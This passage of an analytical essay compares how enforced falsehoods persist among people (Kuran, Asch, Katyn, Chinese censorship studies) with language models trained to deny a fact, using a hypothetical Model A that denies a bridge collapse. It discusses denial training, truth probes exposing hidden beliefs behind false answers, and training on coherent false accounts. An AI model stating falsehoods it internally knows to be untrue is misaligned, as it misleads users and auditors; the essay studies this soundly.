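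A recent mathematical model adds a way for private views to drift within one lifetime. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, point out that many earlier models, including Kuran's, let public statements change but kept private attitudes fixed. In theirs, a private attitude y runs from −1 to 1, and after each round it becomes

y + α(x − y) + β|x̄|(x̄ − y) + γb.

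Here x is what the person did in public, and x̄ is the average of what others did. The weights α and β set how strongly x and x̄ affect the attitude. The term b is any benefit attached to the new norm, and γ sets its effect.

Suppose a woman strongly believes that people should talk about the bridge collapse, so y = 0.8. She and everyone else publicly take the opposite position, so x and x̄ are both −1. With α = β = 0.1 and no benefit, her attitude falls to 0.44 after one round and to −0.08 after three, so she now favours silence. If α and β are both 0.02, her attitude takes 15 rounds to turn negative.

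Gavrilets and colleagues assign the smaller numbers to "tight" cultures, in which norms are strict and dissent is punished, because people there know that public behaviour is a poor guide to what others think. If they are right, harsh enforcement could preserve private dissent for longer than mild pressure would. Their choice of numbers is an assumption drawn from theory, and they acknowledge that the numbers still need calibration against data. The model also describes attitudes to norms rather than beliefs about facts, so the woman could come to favour silence and still know that the bridge fell.

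### A false tradition that faded

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) tested whether a falsehood can outlive the people who introduced it. They used an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room appears to move. People judging alone said it moved about four inches. The researchers then formed small groups, mostly of accomplices, who said aloud that it moved about 15 inches. Newcomers at first gave similar answers. The researchers replaced one member at a time, first the accomplices and later the subjects who had heard them.

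The exaggerated estimates survived for several generations after the last accomplice had left, then returned to the normal level. Each newcomer heard the group's estimates but also looked at the light, and gave an estimate a little closer to what people see without influence. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone cannot sustain an arbitrary belief forever.

Dallinger's *Transmitting functions* describes a related result from 2007. Researchers taught people a relationship between two quantities, tested them, and used each person's answers to teach the next person in the chain. Over time, the answers came to match what learners had expected from the start.

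These results give little reason to expect a false belief about the Ostrey Bridge to fade. The false tradition faded because every newcomer could look at the light themselves, but nobody born after 2019 can watch the bridge fall. If accounts passed along a chain of people drift towards what those people already expect, they will probably drift towards the bridge still standing, since most bridges are. People also rely more on tradition when they find it hard to check their own results, as researchers found with chains of people building towers.

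### Textbooks, schooling and uncensored news

Three studies of real populations show how far official messages reach, though only one of them measured knowledge of facts.

*Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), by Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, studied a reform of Chinese high-school politics textbooks. Provinces introduced the new books in different years between 2004 and 2010, so students of nearly the same age from the same province had used different versions. In a survey of almost 2,000 students at Peking University, those taught from the new books trusted government officials more, were more likely to regard China as democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The survey measured attitudes and interpretations, so it doesn't show whether the students came to hold false beliefs about particular events.

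Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, found in surveys from 1996 and 2006 that Germans who had grown up under the Nazi regime still expressed more antisemitic views than people born earlier or later. The difference was larger in places where antisemitic parties had already done well before the First World War. The effect of Nazi schooling therefore outlasted more than 50 years of contrary public teaching, and it was strongest where the schooling agreed with what children heard at home. This too is evidence about prejudice, which new facts may do little to change.

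Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, measured knowledge as well as attitudes. They gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Access alone had almost no effect, because few students used it to read politically sensitive news. The researchers also encouraged some students to visit foreign news sites for a while, and these students kept reading them after the encouragement ended. They learned more about censored events and changed their beliefs, attitudes and plans. What they learned spread only weakly to other students.

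This is some of the best support for Kuran's claim. The truth was a few clicks away, but people who did not know what they were missing had little reason to look for it. In the same experiment, a modest push was enough to reverse their ignorance.

There is weaker evidence that people lose knowledge of a specific event. For *The People's Republic of Amnesia* (2014), the journalist Louisa Lim showed 100 students in Beijing the photograph of a man standing in front of a column of tanks in 1989, and only 15 recognised it. That fits Kuran's account of a generation that never heard the truth. But some students may have recognised the photograph and thought it safer to deny it, so the test could not fully distinguish students who didn't know from students who hid what they knew. An auditor who relies on Model A's answers has the same problem.

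### Katyn, and why it was not forgotten

Some enforced falsehoods fail to change what people privately believe. In the spring of 1940, the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them army officers, at Katyn and other sites. After German forces announced the discovery of graves in 1943, the Soviet government blamed the Germans and dated the killings to 1941. Poland's communist government enforced this version after the war. The Soviet Union did not admit responsibility until April 1990, but the truth remained widely known in Poland throughout.

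The Soviet account was false but coherent, with a culprit, a date and an official commission. It failed to displace the truth for reasons that fit Kuran's conditions. Thousands of families had their own evidence, because the prisoners' letters had stopped in the spring of 1940, long before the Germans reached the area. Relatives told their children in private. Poles abroad published documents and testimony, which foreign radio stations broadcast into Poland. Many Poles also distrusted the government that repeated the Soviet account.

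Private conversation also lets people learn what others think before anyone will say it in public, as Kuran observes of dinner parties in Mounk's *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*. He also describes Turkey, where resentment of state restrictions on religion stayed mostly hidden for decades and then helped bring Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to power. This case shows that preferences can survive suppression, but each generation experienced the restrictions for itself, which made the resentment easier to preserve than a fact would be.

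Hidden knowledge can return very quickly once it is safe to express. Kuran explains this with thresholds. Suppose four residents would speak publicly about the collapse once one, two, three and four others had done so. If a fifth person speaks first, all four follow. But if the most willing of the four needs to hear two others first, the fifth person remains alone, even though the residents know just as much as before. Knowledge can return this way only while people still remember what happened. If everyone in the town were under 20 and had never heard of the collapse, nobody would have anything to add.

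Cases like Katyn also make the truth seem to survive more often than it does. We know about them because somebody preserved the evidence. If a denial succeeded completely, about an event that left few witnesses and no archive abroad, we would not know to count it.

### Where people and models resemble each other

The clearest parallel between a person and a single model is that what each says in public can differ from what it holds internally. Asch's written answers and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' truth probes both revealed true beliefs behind false statements. But Asch's subjects had motives for answering falsely, such as fear of looking foolish, which weakened when they could write instead of speaking. Model A gives its denial because training made that answer more probable. Assuring the model that nobody will punish it for telling the truth may change its answer if those words happen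 to make the truth more probable, but it does not undo that training.

Falsehoods with supporting details also seem to have a stronger effect than bare denials in both people and models. Participants who invented episodes later remembered them as real, whereas those who simply denied an event mostly kept their memory of it. Models show a similar difference between training on coherent false accounts and training on bare denials. The damage appeared over weeks in people, as they forgot where an idea had come from, but it appears during training in models. The human and model results are consistent, but the human experiments are not evidence for the mechanism in models.

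The parallel between people and models is weaker for plausibility. Asch's subjects agreed more often with small errors than with large ones, and Slocum and colleagues' models took up plausible claims more readily than absurd ones. But Asch measured what people said, and their private beliefs may have followed a different pattern.

The comparison with people fails on the point that matters most for whether Model A keeps the truth. Threats change what a person chooses to say without altering the memory, whereas denial training adjusts the same weights that store the fact. Training also keeps pushing a model towards the denial until it complies, while Asch's subjects gave way hardly more often as the rounds went on. The finding that people usually still believe what they deny therefore doesn't show that models do, and the case that their knowledge survives has to rest on experiments with models.

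Copies of Model A also lack the individual differences found among people. In Asch's groups, 29 of 123 people never gave way, and one such person can help others resist. Every copy of Model A has the same weights. Its answers may vary with the prompt or by chance, but no copy is inherently more resistant than the others or has separately learned from a witness that the bridge fell. Dissent would have to come from models made by other developers.

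### Where successors resemble each other

Across generations, the comparison with people holds best for a Model B that starts from random weights and learns from what earlier models wrote. Like the grandchildren in Kuran's account, it has no access to anything its predecessors left unstated.

Kuran's conclusion that people stop thinking of ideas that go unsaid does not carry over to a Model B that its developer builds from Model A's weights, because people do not inherit anything like weights. Voigtländer and Voth studied the lasting effects of Nazi schooling on the same people later in life, so their result is closer to a single model keeping an old falsehood after training on new text than to one model inheriting it from another.

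The private talk that kept the memory of Katyn alive has only a partial equivalent in models. Model A may reveal the truth in answer to an unusual prompt, as some censored models do, but that answer can reach later models only if somebody publishes it or a developer trains on it. Archives are a better equivalent. Model B can learn about the collapse from a 2019 newspaper report even if every witness is dead, and learning this way doesn't depend on courage or curiosity. Chen and Yang's students could ignore uncensored news, whereas a model in pretraining processes whatever text its developer supplies.

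That advantage has a drawback. Many Poles discounted the official account of Katyn because they knew why the government was giving it, whereas Slocum and colleagues' models absorbed plausible claims even from documents labelled as false. Ten thousand copies of a ministry's statement might have made a Polish reader in 1975 suspect that the ministry was hiding something. If Krestnikov's networks are a guide, the same copies would make Model B more likely to repeat the statement.

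A model that learns only from text also can't check a claim by looking. People in Jacobs and Campbell's experiment drifted back to the truth because they could see the light themselves. The model may still be able to infer what happened from pages about the ferry, the memorial and the new bridge. People have less of an advantage over the model than it seems, because they can't observe past events either. A young resident would have to work out what happened from much the same clues, such as the 43 names on the memorial.

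The last difference is speed. Kuran's process depends on witnesses dying. That takes decades, which leaves time for a government to fall, an archive to open or a relative to speak. OpenAI, Google and other developers replace their models within months. A developer could train several successors of Model A while everyone who saw the Ostrey Bridge collapse was still alive.
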